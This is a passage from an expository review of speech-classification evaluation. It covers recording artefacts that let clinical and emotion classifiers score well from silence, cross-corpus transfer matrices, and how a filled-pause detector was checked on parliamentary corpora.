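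Classifiers readily take such shortcuts. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* trained classifiers on speech in which each class had its own noise. On four emotions from IEMOCAP, with noise ten times weaker than the speech, unweighted average recall (UAR) was 94.4% on noisy test clips but 28.2% on clean ones, close to the 25% expected by chance. A classifier trained and tested on clean speech reached 59.3%.

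Real corpora have no clean versions to compare with, so researchers look for artefacts in the parts of a recording where nobody speaks. They use a voice activity detector to find the speech, cut it out, join what is left, and train a classifier to predict the diagnosis from it. The remaining audio contains background noise, electrical hum and traces of processing. If the classifier beats chance on held-out speakers, the recordings probably contain artefacts that reveal the diagnosis. *A Toolkit for Detecting Spurious Correlations in Speech Datasets* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2026) provides public software that runs this test. It suits any corpus whose classes come from different sources, including collections of genuine and synthetic speech.

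### Perfect scores from silence

Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, ran the test on two English corpora of dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by damage to the nervous system. Both corpora are commonly used for speech recognition, where varied recording conditions do no harm, but researchers had also used them to validate dysarthria detectors. The estimated signal-to-noise ratio averaged −7.6 dB for dysarthric speakers and 3.7 dB for controls in UA-Speech, and −4.0 dB and 2.1 dB in TORGO.

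Schu and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier, holding out one speaker at a time. On UA-Speech, a simple classifier using spectral features classified 81.0% of speakers correctly from their speech and 100% from the non-speech parts of the recordings. On TORGO, a network that learned compressed spectrograms got 71.1% from speech and 100% from non-speech. Fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 scored 97.6% on the non-speech parts of UA-Speech but only 57.8% on those of TORGO, perhaps because TORGO has much less audio for fine-tuning. With its encoder frozen, wav2vec 2.0 stayed near chance on the non-speech parts of both.

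The Pitt corpus, the largest public collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, has the same fault. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) described the problem in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on recordings of people describing a picture, and compared Pitt with a Mandarin corpus that uses the same picture. They then repeated the test after reducing steady background noise and evening out the volume. The table shows accuracy.

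| Input | Pitt, original | Pitt, cleaned | Mandarin, original | Mandarin, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 74.8% |
| Silence only | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% | 58.8% |

The 63.1% accuracy on silence from the cleaned Pitt recordings is probably no better than chance. Liu and colleagues kept one recording per person, and 168 of the 267 people had Alzheimer's disease, so always answering "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. Cleaning hardly changed the Mandarin scores, which suggests it did little damage to the speech. Much of the 15-point fall on whole Pitt recordings therefore probably came from removing the artefact.

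Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, labelling each interviewer's clip with the participant's diagnosis. With the same classifier design, accuracy was 83.1% on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin corpus. Interviewers may talk differently to someone who is struggling with the task, but given the gap between the corpora, recording conditions probably explain most of the Pitt result.

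Cleaning the audio does not always remove recording artefacts. ADReSSo, a challenge dataset derived from Pitt, had already undergone noise removal and volume normalisation, yet a classifier using only its silence still reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with a majority-class baseline of about 51%. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer’s Speech Datasets* (2024) also found above-chance detection of Alzheimer’s from the non-speech parts of ADReSSo.

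### Five more clinical corpora

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) examined how common the fault is in five clinical corpora. They trained classifiers on either the first second of each recording, the full recording or the silence alone, with and without noise reduction. They ran every test with three sets of features: 6,373 acoustic measurements, a smaller set of 88, and wav2vec 2.0 vectors. The classifiers used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and were trained on about 80% of the speakers and tested on the rest.

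Four of the classifiers predicted a diagnosis. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the task there was to identify the recording site. The table gives the weighted F1 (the average of each class's F1, weighted by class size) for the wav2vec 2.0 features.

| Corpus, task and speakers | First second | Full | Silence | Denoised first second | Denoised full | Denoised silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
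| TORGO, dysarthria, 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DAIC, depression, 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS, recording site, 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's, 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's, 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

On TORGO and UCLASS, classifiers did better on silence than on full recordings with all three feature sets, but on the two Parkinson's corpora they never did. The pattern is therefore less uniform than Jouaiti and Ma's conclusion that silence frequently matched or beat full recordings across all the corpora. On MDVR-KCL, the score fell from 0.74 on full recordings to 0.46 on silence, so the information the classifier used was mostly in the speech, or at least not in the gaps. The UCLASS result shows that a recording site is easy to recognise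 without speech, but it is not evidence about diagnosis.

The test sets are also very small, because a fifth of the speakers is only three people in TORGO and seven or eight in MDVR-KCL. With the largest feature set, the score from MDVR-KCL silence rose from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise reduction, probably in large part by chance. The TORGO score of 0.90 also conflicts with the 57.8% that Schu and colleagues got from frozen wav2vec 2.0 on the same corpus, although they used a different classifier and tested every speaker in turn. The evidence of an artefact in TORGO is still strong, because it also showed up with their other classifiers.

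Weighted F1 makes the depression results look better than they are. Only 66 of the 275 people in DAIC have depression, so a classifier that always answers "not depressed" has an F1 of 0.86 on the larger class and 0 on the smaller one, which gives a weighted F1 of 0.66. Several of the DAIC scores are no higher than that. The raw first second and the full interview also give identical scores with each feature set (0.66, 0.75 and 0.74), which is surprising for inputs of such different lengths and may point to a processing error.

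Noise reduction lowered the silence score in 11 of the 15 combinations of corpus and feature set but did not reliably remove the artefact. TORGO's silence still scored 0.71 to 0.74, and its denoised first second, which usually contains no speech, scored up to 0.91. Jouaiti and Ma found that the most important of the 88 measurements on TORGO concerned loudness, which depends on the microphone's position and settings. After they equalised the loudness, silence scored 0.92, so loudness was not the only cue.

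Noise reduction can also create new cues, because the distortion it leaves depends on the original noise. In *Exploring In-Context Learning Capabilities of ChatGPT for Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri, Otroshi Shahreza and Kodrasi (2025) give this as a reason to distrust the noise-reduced release of UA-Speech, on which their baseline network scored 95.2%. The emotion experiment supports their concern, since the classifier reached 85.4% after one enhancement program had processed the noisy training and test clips, far above the 59.3% possible from clean speech.

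### What silence can and cannot reveal

Pauses can be symptoms, so a high score from silence does not always indicate a recording artefact. *The order in speech disorder* (2025), a review of clinical speech classification, reports that the number and length of pauses help identify Alzheimer's disease. *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) also lists more frequent pauses as a candidate marker. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by joining each person's silences and using only the first 35 seconds, which hides the length of each pause. The joins may still be audible, however, and a person who pauses more often has more of them.

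A voice activity detector can miss speech and leave it in the supposed silence. Jouaiti and Ma counted a stretch as speech only if the detector's score reached a strict threshold of 0.8, and people with Parkinson's disease often speak quietly, so some faint speech may have stayed in. This could explain why classifiers given only the silence scored 0.65 to 0.71 on Neurovoz, even though its creators report using the same room conditions and equipment for everyone.

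Simpler audits have the same ambiguity. In *XPPG-PCA*, Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2025) compared the length of each recording with listeners' ratings of speech severity in three Dutch corpora of cancer patients. The correlation was −0.62 in one, −0.72 in another and −0.03 in the third, which had only eight rated speakers. A classifier could easily use length as a shortcut, but severely affected people also speak more slowly, so some of the correlation is clinically meaningful.

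A chance-level score on silence does not show that a corpus is free of recording artefacts. Room echo is hard to hear until someone speaks, and the microphone also changes the sound of the voice. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) could predict a standard measure of echo from HuBERT vectors of the speech in ADReSSo, but not from vectors of the silence. That measure differed between patients and controls in the training recordings, although a difference in speaking rhythm could also cause this.

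Kopar and colleagues then tested whether a classifier depends on recording conditions when speech is present. They trained it on the original recordings, froze it, added noise or echo to the audio and counted how many diagnoses changed. With vectors from HuBERT's first layer, artificial noise changed 51% of the diagnoses and simulated echo changed 8%. They also computed the average change that noise made to the vectors. Adding this average inside the encoder changed 42% of the diagnoses from the classifier's best layer.

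Unfamiliar noise can confuse any classifier, so these changes alone do not prove that this one had learned a shortcut. However, most of the distortions pushed the vectors towards one diagnosis or the other more strongly than random changes of the same size did. The original recordings of patients and controls did not differ significantly in noise level, so comparing average noise levels would not have revealed the classifier's sensitivity.

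### Why held-out speakers do not reveal the fault

Because most of these corpora are small, researchers worry that a classifier will recognise individual voices, so they keep each speaker in either the training or the test set. This stops speaker identity from leaking between the sets, but held-out patients were still recorded in the patients' room and held-out controls in the controls' room, so a classifier that relies on differences between the rooms works as well on new speakers as on old ones. *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* (Amiri and Kodrasi, 2024) reports a controlled test in which a Parkinson's detector scored 99.9% on held-out speakers with the same noises as in training and 54.1% on clean speech. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) describes the same limitation for any split of a single dataset.

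Comparing a classifier with one trained on shuffled labels does not rule out recording artefacts either. In *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets*, Wihlborg, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested 17 feature extractors on six corpora, and 94 of the 102 scores were significantly better than those of classifiers trained on randomly reassigned diagnoses. But shuffling also breaks the link between diagnosis and room, so a classifier that relies entirely on the room can pass this test. The six corpora included UA-Speech and TORGO, whose artefacts Wihlborg and colleagues had reproduced.

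A silence baseline exposes many recording artefacts, and recording every group in the same way prevents them. Matching speakers on age and sex doesn't remove differences in recording conditions. *Comparator Loss* (Webber, Watts and colleagues, 2025) matched three groups of users of a service that creates synthetic voices for people who expect to lose their own. Balancing the groups required adding healthy volunteers, many of whom had recorded under more controlled conditions. The resulting model separated healthy speakers from people with a diagnosis but no self-reported speech problems with an AUC of 0.97, but separated those people from users whose speech was already affected with an AUC of only 0.93. The second task should have been easier because it involved audible symptoms, so recording differences probably raised the 0.97. The 0.93 is more trustworthy because both patient groups used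 the same service under similar conditions.

Testing on a second corpus with different recording conditions is a further check, because a shortcut learned from the first will rarely work there. Parkinson's detectors that Wihlborg and colleagues trained on Neurovoz averaged 79.6% accuracy on held-out Neurovoz speakers and 51.1% on a Slovak corpus, where chance is 50%. Neurovoz is Spanish, so the drop may come from the language, the symptoms or the recording conditions. Webber and colleagues trained a model on English speakers that separated Neurovoz's patients from its controls with an AUC of 0.84, though the same approach with a standard classification loss reached only 0.65. Some signs of Parkinson's disease in Neurovoz therefore seem to carry over between corpora, even if a classifier trained only on Neurovoz does not learn them.

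## Training on one corpus and testing on another

Testing on a second corpus can reveal that a classifier relies on the recording room, but the score is hard to interpret because the second corpus may also be harder or use its labels differently. In emotion recognition, for example, *EmoBox* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gathers 32 corpora in 14 languages. In at least 25 of them, actors perform the emotions, often in a quiet studio, and the label is normally the emotion the actor intended. In natural corpora such as MSP-Podcast, the labels come from raters' votes. According to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), acted recordings may also miss the complexity and spontaneity of everyday emotional speech. When a classifier trained on acted speech is tested on podcasts, both the recording conditions and the annotation method therefore change.

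### The train-by-test matrix

Researchers usually arrange cross-corpus results in a matrix with one row for each training corpus and one column for each test corpus. The diagonal cells hold the in-corpus scores and the other cells hold the cross-corpus scores. *SER Evals* (Osman, Kaplan and Nadeem, 2024) summarises such a matrix with three averages. The mean of the diagonal measures how well classifiers separate emotions within a corpus. The other two averages leave out the diagonal cells. The mean of a row measures how well training on that corpus carries over to others, and the mean of a column measures how well classifiers trained on other corpora do on that one.

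The matrix below comes from the November 2026 study by Kaloga and Kodrasi. It gives the unweighted average recall (UAR), in per cent, of classifiers with a frozen HuBERT encoder and a small head, before adaptation to the target corpus. All three corpora are English, and the four classes are anger, happiness, sadness and neutral, so chance is 25%.

| Training corpus | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MSP-Podcast |
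|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 86.4 | 50.1 | 39.2 |
| IEMOCAP | 57.6 | 66.4 | 38.5 |
| MSP-Podcast | 36.8 | 38.0 | 37.4 |

The diagonal cell of each column is the target-trained reference for that corpus. Comparing a cell with the diagonal cell in its row gives the total drop, and comparing it with the diagonal cell in its column gives the transfer loss. The classifier trained on CREMA-D falls by 47.2 points when tested on MSP-Podcast. A classifier trained on MSP-Podcast itself reaches only 37.4%, so the difference in difficulty is 49.0 points and the transfer loss is −1.8. On IEMOCAP, the 36.3-point drop consists of 20.0 points of difficulty and 16.3 of transfer loss.

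A small drop can be just as misleading, because the transfer loss may still be large. The classifier trained on MSP-Podcast scores 37.4% on that corpus and 36.8% on CREMA-D, a drop of only 0.6 points. Its transfer loss is 49.6 points, because a classifier trained on CREMA-D scores 86.4% on CREMA-D.

Differences in difficulty between corpora cancel out when averaged over a complete matrix. If corpus B is 20 points harder than corpus A, this adds 20 points to the drop from A to B and subtracts 20 from the drop from B to A. The average transfer loss is therefore the mean of the diagonal (63.4%) minus the mean of the other cells (43.4%), or 20.0 points. This works only if both means cover the same corpora.

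### How far to trust the MSP-Podcast reference

The comparison of 39.2% with 37.4% is fair only if both figures come from the same test clips. They probably do, because Kaloga and Kodrasi kept the same four emotions in all three corpora and rotated the test groups so that each speaker appeared in the test set exactly once. However, they do not explicitly say that the clips were identical.

A reference from another paper would not have worked, because papers use the name MSP-Podcast for very different collections. The version in *EmoBox* has eight emotions and 73,042 clips, about six times as many as Kaloga and Kodrasi used. Release 2.0, which *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* uses, has nine classes and 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers.

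The reference could also be too low because Kaloga and Kodrasi trained with the standard classification loss, which favours common classes. It did not lack data, since CREMA-D has only 4,900 clips with the four emotions. In *EmoBox*, heads on ten different encoders reached a UAR of 15.5% to 22.2% on the eight emotions of MSP-Podcast, where chance is 12.5%. Their plain accuracy was much higher, at 37% to 44%, which suggests that they mostly predicted the common emotions. The MSP-Podcast classifier of Kaloga and Kodrasi also did poorly on the two easier corpora, so it may simply be weak.

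Weighting each emotion equally in training, or fine-tuning the encoder, might produce a better reference. However, the reference would have to reach 62.8% before transfer loss explained half of the 47.2-point drop. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to MSP-Podcast being harder to classify, at least for classifiers of this design. Some of that difficulty comes from the labels, because raters agree less often on MSP-Podcast than on IEMOCAP.

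### SER Evals and the fall to near chance

Osman and colleagues tested nine encoders on 19 corpora in 2024. They mapped every corpus's labels to eight common classes, including "other". After the mapping, they treated nine corpora as having the same classes and used only those for the cross-corpus scores. They discarded the clips labelled "other" and prevented the classifiers from predicting that class.

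They also corrected for class-balance shift. If only the class balance differs between source and target, Bayes' rule gives

p_T(y|x) ∝ p_S(y|x) · p_T(y)/p_S(y),

where S is the source corpus and T the target. The correction, called logit adjustment, adds log p_T(y) − log p_S(y) to the score of each class before the classifier picks the highest. Suppose that neutral clips are 26 times as common as fearful ones in the source corpus and equally common in the target. The adjustment then raises the score for fear by log 26, about 3.3, relative to neutral. It requires the class shares of the target corpus, which someone with an unlabelled corpus would not know, so the cross-corpus scores are a little optimistic in this respect.

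The Whisper-large-v2 encoder had a macro-F1 (the average of each emotion's F1) of 0.78 when trained and tested on the same corpus, and 0.19 when tested on other corpora. Random guessing among seven equally common emotions would score 0.14. No encoder averaged more than 0.20 on other corpora.

The gap of 0.59 is somewhat misleading because the in-corpus mean covers all 19 corpora and the cross-corpus mean covers only nine, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty between corpora. Some of the other ten corpora have only four or five emotions, and one German corpus has a single speaker, whose voice must appear in both training and test clips. But even if the nine corpora's in-corpus scores averaged a full standard deviation (0.19) below the mean for all 19, the gap would still be about 0.39.

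### A model pretrained for non-verbal cues

*Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier benchmarks left out encoders pretrained for the non-verbal side of speech, such as intonation and rhythm. It compares one of these, TRILLsson, with seven other encoders on five acted corpora, using the five emotions shared by all of them. TRILLsson is a compact network trained to imitate a larger model of the same kind. The table shows accuracy in per cent with TRILLsson frozen and a small convolutional network on top. Chance is about 20%, and the means leave out the diagonal.

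| Training corpus | CREMA-D | MESD | EmoDB | AESDD | RAVDESS | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (English) | 79.7 | 51.7 | 79.3 | 67.9 | 72.4 | 67.8 |
| MESD (Spanish) | 49.7 | 88.9 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 48.7 | 54.8 |
| EmoDB (German) | 54.8 | 55.6 | 98.7 | 73.9 | 72.4 | 64.2 |
| AESDD (Greek) | 53.2 | 53.3 | 91.1 | 93.4 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| RAVDESS (English) | 62.2 | 54.0 | 80.0 | 58.8 | 96.4 | 63.8 |
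| Column mean | 55.0 | 53.6 | 77.1 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 63.5 |

TRILLsson averaged 63.5% across corpora, 27.9 points below its in-corpus mean of 91.4%. A network pretrained to recognise speakers came second with an average of 44.0%, and Whisper's encoder averaged 41.3%.

The row means are not directly comparable because each row leaves out a different test corpus. The classifier trained on CREMA-D has the highest row mean partly because its mean excludes CREMA-D, which is hard for every other classifier. When the classifiers trained on AESDD and CREMA-D are compared on the three corpora that neither was trained on, the AESDD classifier averaged 71.3% and the CREMA-D classifier averaged 67.8%.

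A low column mean can reflect a hard test corpus or a mismatch with the training corpora. The diagonal, which shows scores for training and testing on the same corpus, helps to separate the two. Classifiers trained on other corpora average 53.6% on MESD, but a classifier trained on MESD reaches 88.9%, so the corpus is not hard in itself. MESD consists of single words, which may be too different from the sentences in the other corpora.

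All five corpora contain acted speech, so TRILLsson's advantage may not extend to podcasts. The comparison also used a small Whisper model with 74 million weights, while the large versions that led SER Evals have 636 million. Phukan and colleagues do not say whether they kept speakers separate in the in-corpus tests. If they did not, the in-corpus scores are too high and the 27.9-point loss is too large, but the cross-corpus scores are unaffected. The two cells of 72.4% also have identical F1 scores, which may be a copying error.

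### A small network in 2026

The *EmoBox* protocol balances its tests more strictly. It uses four English corpora: IEMOCAP, RAVDESS, the British acted corpus SAVEE, and MELD, which consists of dialogue from the television series *Friends*. Each test set has 240 clips, 60 for each of four emotions, so chance is 25%. Vo, Hoang and Do (*SETEAB*, September 2026) applied this protocol to a network with about half a million weights that learns directly from spectrograms, without a pretrained encoder. Its accuracy averaged 37.5% over the 12 combinations of different training and test corpora, ranging from 27.1% when trained on RAVDESS and tested on MELD to 48.3% when trained on IEMOCAP and tested on RAVDESS.

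Whisper-large-v3, whose encoder is more than a thousand times larger, does better in *EmoBox*, averaging 46.8% over the same 12 pairs. Both figures are inflated because Ma and colleagues kept only test clips on which another emotion model agreed with the original label. This filter was meant to remove annotation errors, but it also removes clips whose labels are open to dispute.

The 12 pairs do not show how much of the error is transfer loss, because nobody reports the score of a classifier trained and tested on the same corpus with these 240 clips. Vo and colleagues report an in-corpus average of 47.7%, but it comes from a different mix of corpora with up to eight emotions, so subtracting 37.5 from it would not measure transfer loss. The results for individual pairs are also imprecise, since an accuracy of 38% on 240 clips has a 95% interval of about six points either way.

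### The choice of shared classes

Before training on one corpus and testing on another, researchers have to decide which emotions to compare. In *What Does it Take to Generalize SER Model Across Datasets?*, Ibrahim, Shehata and colleagues (2024) counted 19 different labels in the English parts of 11 corpora, including "sleepy" and "apologetic". Anger is the only label that appears in all 11.

Fewer classes make the task easier. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper separately on each corpus. Its accuracy on held-out speakers averaged 75.8% with at most four emotions per corpus and 63.2% with all the original labels. On IEMOCAP, it fell from 72.4% to 56.1% when all the labels were used. Kaloga and Kodrasi's in-corpus score on CREMA-D was 86.4% with four emotions and 75.2% with six. Part of the difference arises because random guessing scores 25% with four classes and 17% with six. The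 rest depends on how easily people and classifiers confuse the discarded emotions with the remaining ones.

Mapping can also change what a label means. IEMOCAP has 595 clips labelled "happy" and 1,041 labelled "excited", and the usual four-class version merges them, so almost two thirds of the merged class is excited speech. The same version drops 1,849 clips labelled "frustrated", an emotion that is easy to confuse with anger. If a classifier trained on the merged class misses quiet contentment in another corpus, the error counts as transfer loss although the mapping caused it. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* keeps all nine classes of MSP-Podcast because merging them would change the distribution of the raters' votes. Chou found that the rule for combining those votes also changes the scores of classifiers trained on MSP-Podcast and tested on MSP-Improv.

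### Why a matrix cannot name the cause

Ma and colleagues describe their four test corpora by the source of the emotion, the accent and the quality of the recording.

| Corpus | Source of the emotion | Accent | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | elicited | English | crosstalk |
| MELD | spontaneous | English | noisy |
| RAVDESS | acted | North American | clean |
| SAVEE | acted | British | clean |

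The two acted corpora, RAVDESS and SAVEE, are clean, and MELD, the only one described as spontaneous, is noisy. If a classifier trained on RAVDESS does badly on MELD, the noise and the style of speech explain the result equally well. The best of Whisper's 12 results, 66.9%, came from training on SAVEE and testing on RAVDESS, the two most similar corpora. Their similarity probably helped, but both are acted and cleanly recorded, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. Adding more acted corpora would not separate the two effects, because acted corpora usually come from studios.

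Some researchers acknowledge these differences and still name a single cause. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark for detecting synthetic emotional speech, compares an acted corpus, ESD, with MSP-Podcast. It treats this as a comparison of acted and spontaneous speech, although it notes that the corpora also differ in speaking style (read or natural), recording conditions (studio or varied), sentences (repeated or free) and speakers.

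The effect of language is equally hard to isolate. Kaloga and Kodrasi also tested transfer between acted corpora in different languages, using six emotions for most pairs. A classifier trained on the Italian corpus EMOVO scored 72.1% on the German EmoDB, higher than the 67.3% it scored on Italian. A classifier trained on EmoDB scored 49.3% on EMOVO and 30.9% on the English CREMA-D. A change of language does not prevent transfer, but these results don't show how much it lowers scores, because the corpora also have different actors, sentences and microphones.

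Comparisons within one corpus give better evidence about causes. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) has a scripted and an improvised part, which share a language and a recording project. Classifiers trained on the improvised part transferred better to other corpora in most cases, which suggests that speaking style matters, although the two parts also differ in their range of words. When THAI-SER and IEMOCAP were trimmed to similar proportions of men and women, improvised speech and each emotion, the classifier trained on THAI-SER still did better on EmoDB and EMOVO. Those proportions therefore cannot account for its advantage, but differences in recordings, raters or actors could.

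The raters' effect is easier to see when the audio stays fixed, as in the annotator-matching experiment on MSP-Improv. *More Similar than Dissimilar*, which reports that experiment, also measured how well each clip's average rating agrees with its individual ratings. For activation, the concordance was 0.729 in IEMOCAP, 0.517 in MSP-Improv and 0.352 in MuSE. Even a perfect predictor of the average would therefore disagree with most individual raters in MuSE. IEMOCAP's figure is high partly because only a few raters labelled each clip, so each rating strongly influences the average.

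### Does the best classifier in-corpus transfer best?

Users often choose an encoder by its published in-corpus score, and the ranking of encoders mostly holds on other corpora when scores are averaged over several corpora. In SER Evals, the rank correlation between the nine encoders' in-corpus and cross-corpus averages is 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It is 0.81 for the eight encoders that Phukan and colleagues compared. In *EmoBox*, the correlation between the ten encoders' in-corpus scores on IEMOCAP and their averages over the 12 pairs is 0.84, and the top four encoders are in the same order. These samples are small, and some of the encoders are closely related, such as the four versions of Whisper in SER Evals.

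Averages over many corpora hide reversals in model rankings that a user with one training corpus would face. Phukan and colleagues found that MMS, a large multilingual encoder, ranked second of eight models on CREMA-D, with 76.5%. With the same training data, it ranked fifth on the other four corpora, with an average of 44.2%. The speaker-recognition network ranked last on CREMA-D, with 68.1%, but fourth on the other corpora, with an average of 45.7%.

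Vo and colleagues also report that the base version of wav2vec 2.0 (95 million weights) had a higher in-corpus average than TIM-Net (about 0.12 million weights), at 45.1% against 42.2%, but a lower cross-corpus average, at 27.7% against 32.2%. The in-corpus and cross-corpus averages cover partly different corpora, which weakens the comparison. However, wav2vec 2.0 base showed a similar drop in *EmoBox*, where it came sixth on IEMOCAP but had the lowest cross-corpus average of the ten encoders.

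The largest reversal involves systems that use both speech and a transcript. *M4SER* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two such systems, SAMS and MF-AED-AEC, which performed similarly in-corpus. Their UARs on IEMOCAP were 78.1% and 79.3%, and their accuracies on MELD were 65.4% and 65.5%. After training on IEMOCAP and testing on MELD with four emotions, SAMS had an accuracy of 17.0% and MF-AED-AEC 56.0%. After training on MELD and testing on IEMOCAP, their UARs were 33.9% and 60.6%. A plain combination of a speech encoder and a text encoder scored lower than SAMS on IEMOCAP in-corpus, at 75.2%, but higher when trained on MELD and tested on IEMOCAP, at 57.4%.

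About 57% of the MELD clips with these four emotions are neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" would match MF-AED-AEC's accuracy of 56.0%. Weighted F1 would be about 41% for that program, and was 54.2% for MF-AED-AEC and 11.6% for SAMS. The gap between the two systems is therefore real, but some of it may come from the implementation. He et al. had to rebuild SAMS for the cross-corpus test, and its published in-corpus scores relied on human transcripts. They also tuned every system on 30% of the target corpus, so none of these scores come from a fully unseen corpus. Each component they added to their own system raised both its in-corpus UAR on IEMOCAP and its UAR after training on MELD.

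In-corpus scores are a poor guide to choosing a training corpus. In Kaloga and Kodrasi's study, a classifier trained on EmoDB scored 92.5% in-corpus, and one trained on EMOVO scored between 60% and 67%. Yet the EMOVO classifier did better on both of the other corpora, with 37.1% against 30.2% on the French CaFE and 32.1% against 30.9% on CREMA-D. Osman and colleagues found that training on BAUM, a Turkish corpus, gave much better results on other corpora than training on MELD, even though MELD has about nine times as many clips.

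## Applying a hand-trained classifier to large, automatically built corpora

Every corpus in a train-by-test matrix already has labels, but most speech recordings have none, and people build classifiers mainly for those. The only evidence of accuracy on unlabeled recordings is a small hand-checked sample, and how researchers choose that sample can change the accuracy estimate a good deal. The filled-pause detector is a useful example because its makers have documented its training, the hand check and the research that now relies on its output.

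### From Slovenian recordings to four parliaments

Ljubešić and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained encoder on the ROG recordings, using the 1,314 hand-marked Slovenian pauses. They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second pieces and labelled each 20 ms frame 1 if it fell inside a pause and 0 otherwise. They then tested the classifier on 558 other Slovenian pauses and on parliamentary speech in Croatian, Serbian, Czech and Polish.

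*The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and Text Datasets* (Ljubešić, Rupnik and Koržinek, 2024) describes how software built the parliamentary corpora. Parliaments publish recordings and official transcripts separately, and the two often differ in order and content. A speech recogniser first transcribed the audio. A matching program then searched the official transcripts for the passages closest to the recogniser's output, and an alignment step gave each word a time. The software used those times to cut the speeches into sentences, then dropped every sentence in which the official text and the recogniser's output differed by more than 10% of characters. In Croatian, 74% of the recognised speech remained.

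The missing quarter is probably not random. Official transcribers leave out repetitions and repairs to make the text readable, so a speaker who often restarts sentences is more likely to exceed the 10% limit. The corpora may therefore contain a smaller share of hesitant speech than the debates did, but nobody has measured the difference.

To check the detector, Ljubešić and colleagues took 400 sentences per language, each 6 to 20 seconds long, half from men and half from women. They ran the detector on the corpora first, then chose 200 sentences in which it had found a pause and 200 in which it had not. They explain that pauses are so rare in parliament that a random sample would have to be very large to contain a useful number. The annotators started from an empty annotation layer, so the detector's output could not influence them. They marked between 288 and 394 pauses per language.

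### Counting pauses or counting frames

The detector classifies every frame, but Ljubešić and colleagues scored whole pauses. This matters because the exact start of a pause is hard to determine. Suppose a pause lasts 400 ms, or 20 frames, and the annotator includes 100 ms of silence on each side, making 30 frames. A detector that marks only the 20 frames of the pause has a frame-level precision of 100%, a recall of 67% and an F1 of 0.80. Its event-level F1 is 1 because it found the only pause.

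Event-level scoring is suitable for counting pauses but is a poor test of how accurately a classifier measures their length, because a 100 ms detection inside a 600 ms pause counts as much as an exact match. Porupski and Ljubešić (2026), in *Opinionated, Hesitant and Stressed*, say they are now studying pause length, but the existing scores cannot validate that work. Because the Slavic results are event-level scores, they are also not comparable with the frame-level F1 of 0.86 to 0.88 that earlier researchers reached on American telephone calls.

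The table gives the event-level scores before and after applying a clean-up rule that discards detections at the very start or end of a clip and any shorter than 80 ms.

| Test clips | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall, cleaned | Precision, cleaned | F1, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian | 0.973 | 0.914 | 0.943 | 0.959 | 0.922 | 0.940 |
| Croatian | 0.940 | 0.872 | 0.905 | 0.940 | 0.887 | 0.913 |
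| Serbian | 0.974 | 0.900 | 0.936 | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.940 |
| Czech | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.859 | 0.874 |
| Polish | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.917 | 0.903 | 0.947 | 0.924 |

The rule raised F1 in all four parliamentary corpora and lowered it slightly in Slovenian because of how the recordings were cut. Software cut the parliamentary recordings into sentences at the recogniser's word times. In the *ParlaSpeech 3.0* check, these were off by more than 100 ms for 30.6% of words, against 5.3% for the forced aligner. As a result, many clips begin or end with a fragment of a neighbouring word, and a stray vowel or nasal can sound like a short "um". In Czech, the rule removed about 19 false alarms but also about five real pauses. People had cut the Slovenian test recordings by hand, which left few fragments to remove, and the rule discarded about six false alarms and eight real pauses.

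The number of cuts also varies by parliament. The hours and sentence counts in *ParlaSpeech 3.0* give an average sentence length of 12.1 seconds in Croatian and 6.1 in Czech, so a minute of Czech contains about twice as many places where a word may be cut in two. Many Czech sentences must also be shorter than the six-second minimum for test clips, so the published scores don't cover them.

The detector's scores have varied with the test clips. The public page for the model, CLASSLA's *wav2vecbert2-filledPause*, lists an event-level F1 of 0.97 for Serbian and 0.95 for Croatian on earlier test sets, three to four points above the cleaned scores in the table.

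Similarity in the sound of pauses across languages did not predict how well the detector transferred. Filled pauses in Slovenian, Croatian, Serbian and Czech are close to the neutral vowel schwa, while Polish ones are closer to "e". Yet the detector was more precise on Polish than on any other language, and it did worst on Czech. Ljubešić and colleagues infer that the detector uses context as well as vowel quality. However, they compared the sounds using about a thousand pauses per language that the detector had found, so the comparison leaves out any type of pause that the detector misses.

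### The detector against the annotators

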